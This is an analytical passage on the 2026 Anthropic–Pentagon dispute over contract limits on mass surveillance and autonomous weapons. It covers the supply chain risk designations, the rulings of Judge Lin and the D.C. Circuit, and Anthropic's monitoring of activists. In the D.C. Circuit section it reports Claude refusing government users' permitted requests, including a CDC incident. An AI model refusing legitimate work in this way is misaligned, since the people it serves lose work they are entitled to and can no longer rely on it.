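Amodei ranks AI companies last among the actors he fears, which Mowshowitz calls "curious." He still wants the public to watch them, and suggests that they promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda in their own favor, or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. But companies can weaken such promises. Gantt points out that Anthropic has already loosened its voluntary safety policy, and that public shareholders would make a costly red line harder to keep.

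Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes a more basic objection to Amodei's November statement that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes." Lovely replies that such a process would start by asking whether to build machines that can replace human workers, and that no one voted for this. He cites a February interview in which Amodei said that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. In September, Amodei told CBS that he was open to some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, which he thought could take years.

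Amodei's best answer is that stopping is impossible, because other companies would build the technology nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. That might justify his decision to build it, but it doesn't make the decision democratic. Lovely is right that nobody held a vote, though his claim that the public would refuse is untested. Lovely's objection doesn't weaken the case for the red lines, since a government shouldn't spy on its whole population, whoever built the AI.

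In fall 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He drew on job postings and a podcast in which Anthropic security managers described using Samdesk, a risk-detection service. Samdesk had alerted them that protesters had moved a demonstration forward, and the extra hour's notice let the managers take a visiting executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

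Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. It had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracked "concerning behavior over time" to notice escalation early. It had also reported a man to San Francisco police for telling Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights," but declined to give the police the messages. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, sympathized somewhat with Anthropic, since it could be liable if it ignored a real threat. But he warned that AI companies face growing pressure to report people whom the police shouldn't target.

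Boguslaw's evidence doesn't show mass surveillance. Avoiding a protest is ordinary corporate security, and a company should take seriously a threat to shoot its chief executive. Listing activism beside terrorism is harder to defend, because it invites investigators to treat lawful opposition as a danger. The rifle case also shows that Anthropic can report a user to the police for something he typed to Claude, while the police cannot check the accusation against his words. The promises Amodei suggests for AI companies would not limit how they monitor critics or what they do with users' conversations.

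## What happened when the US government rejected the surveillance limit?

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans well before Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The Pentagon had also demanded that Anthropic drop this limit before the essay came out, so the essay didn't cause the dispute.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

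Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounted the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later built them a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

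That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Starting in December, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

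Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services. The order appeared in his memo under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Amodei's essay appeared 17 days later, and the negotiations continued.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which could exclude it from defense work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production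 Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. Amodei later called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

### The two contract limits are not the essay's two red lines

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The two limits he defended that day overlap with the essay's two bright red lines but are not the same.

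| Use of AI | January essay | Limit in the Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Never legitimate | Prohibited |
| Mass propaganda at home | Never legitimate | None |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Acceptable with extreme care and guardrails | Prohibited for now |

Amodei gave different reasons for the two contract limits. He objected to domestic mass surveillance in principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values." A better model wouldn't remove this objection and would probably strengthen it, since a more capable system could learn more about more people.

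Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought AI was not yet reliable enough to power them and proper oversight didn't exist. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He could therefore lift this limit one day without changing his mind about anything in the essay.

Anthropic also worried privately that, for technical reasons, Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from knowing how the models behaved and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations.

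### The Pentagon's case

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on X on 26 February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On this view, Anthropic was demanding protection against something the Pentagon did not want to do and could not legally do.

The Pentagon also worried about relying on Claude during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to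 stop it. Still, a commander shouldn't have to call a supplier during a battle, and an unclear limit could make such calls necessary. Wittes pointed out that "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. An analyst who searched millions of Americans' records for one foreign agent's contacts might not know whether the contract allowed it.

Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal is less convincing while the data broker loophole remains open. If all mass surveillance were illegal, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's limit without giving anything up, though it might have faced arguments over the wording. An "any lawful use" clause also lets the Department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret.

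### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it too had a red line against mass domestic surveillance, but its contract let the Department use its models for all lawful purposes. The surveillance terms required the Department to follow existing law when handling private information for intelligence work, and ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information.

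After critics said these terms added little to existing law, OpenAI announced stronger ones in early March. The Department agreed not to intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services unless the two sides modified the contract.

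The revised terms address the data purchases that worried Amodei, and they cover surveillance of individual Americans as well as whole populations. But the word "intentionally" could exempt data the government collects about Americans while watching foreigners. The terms also describe the restriction as consistent with applicable law, so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows.

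In a memo to Anthropic's employees on 27 February, which The Information published days later, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater." He was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company, and he wrote the memo before OpenAI announced the stronger terms.

### Who should decide?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Voters can remove a president who runs the military badly, but not Amodei. If the few companies with the best AI all adopted the same limit, they would in effect be making national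 policy.

Anthropic's defenders reply that a supplier may decline to sell, and that the government can buy another product instead, as it did from OpenAI. Amodei conceded that choosing contractors was the Department's "prerogative" and offered to help it switch. An article in Lawfare likewise argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor."

Thayer and Anthropic's defenders agree that a company can refuse to sell at all, but they disagree about whether it can sell for some uses and not others. Companies often license software on such terms, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. The military can't switch as easily, because it depends on Claude and removing it takes months. That is a reason to require notice and an orderly handover, which Anthropic had offered, but not to make Anthropic permit every use.

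The argument that elected government should decide also supports leaving the decision to Congress at least as much as leaving it to the Pentagon. An "any lawful use" clause lets the executive branch do whatever Congress hasn't yet prohibited, including things that were impractical when Congress wrote the law. Someone who wants voters' representatives to decide should want Congress to consider AI surveillance directly.

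A supplier's limit is a poor substitute for such a decision. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Anthropic was entitled to refuse, but its refusal could protect Americans only from surveillance that used Claude, and only if the Pentagon kept its word.

### The designations and the lawsuits

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have stopped defense contractors from using Claude even for non-military work.

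Hegseth completed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code allows the Pentagon to exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets federal agencies exclude risky information technology suppliers. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter about Section 3252, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

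Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the 2018 Act. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

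### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier and lawfully end a contract. But she found that the government had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

To win on its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's decision. Lin found direct evidence in Michael's memo justifying the designation, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to change the contract was enough to explain its actions, but the company's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a supply chain risk.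 The government also said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared the company.

She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252. That section covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The government had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

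Officials had also skipped two required steps, giving Anthropic a chance to respond before they acted and explaining to Congress which milder measures they had considered. Lin thought their continuing interest in Anthropic also made their stated fears less credible. In April, the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA had begun using it, according to news reports.

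### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 Act defines supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252. It covers "any person," not just an adversary, who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control something skillfully. The majority therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Together with the questions about the military operation,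 this gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

One of these refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin had given the incident little weight because Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is some evidence that Claude's training can hinder a government user, but it is little evidence about the surveillance limit, which was a contractual promise, not a restriction built into the model.

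Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that this reading will turn a defense against foreign spies into a way to pressure American suppliers. This is a serious problem with the ruling because it weakens the argument that a supplier may simply decline. A company that holds to a limit now risks being excluded from its other customers' defense work as well as losing its own contract.

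On speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had still hired it. The majority also noted that officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Henderson didn't address the speech claim, because she had already concluded that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion.

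### Why the courts disagreed

The different definitions explain much of the disagreement about supply chain risk, but not the one about speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) helps explain the second disagreement by distinguishing Anthropic's refusal from its explanation. Refusing to let a customer use a product in some way is generally conduct, even if the company has noble reasons, while publicly criticizing the customer is speech. The D.C. Circuit thought the government had responded to the refusal, and Lin thought it had responded to the criticism.

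Both explanations are partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier. It doesn't explain why Trump barred Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with it, an order the government admitted had no legal basis. Lin reviewed those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. But the Pentagon made both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so the courts still reached conflicting views of its motives.

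The two courts considered whether the government had the authority to exclude Anthropic, whether it followed fair procedures and whether it punished the company for speaking. Neither decided whether AI mass surveillance is lawful, so Anthropic could win every remaining appeal without limiting what the Pentagon may do with another company's AI.

### The rehearing request and Congress

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the 2018 Act's legislative history undercuts the majority's reliance on a dictionary. The court hadn't announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He pointed to three major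 cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands despite Lin's ruling. The government's appeal of Lin's temporary March order had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and would also restrict autonomous weapons and the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. Unlike a contract term, the surveillance ban would apply whichever company supplied the AI, and elected representatives would have chosen it. But it covers only the Pentagon, so it wouldn't stop the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security from using AI for mass surveillance.
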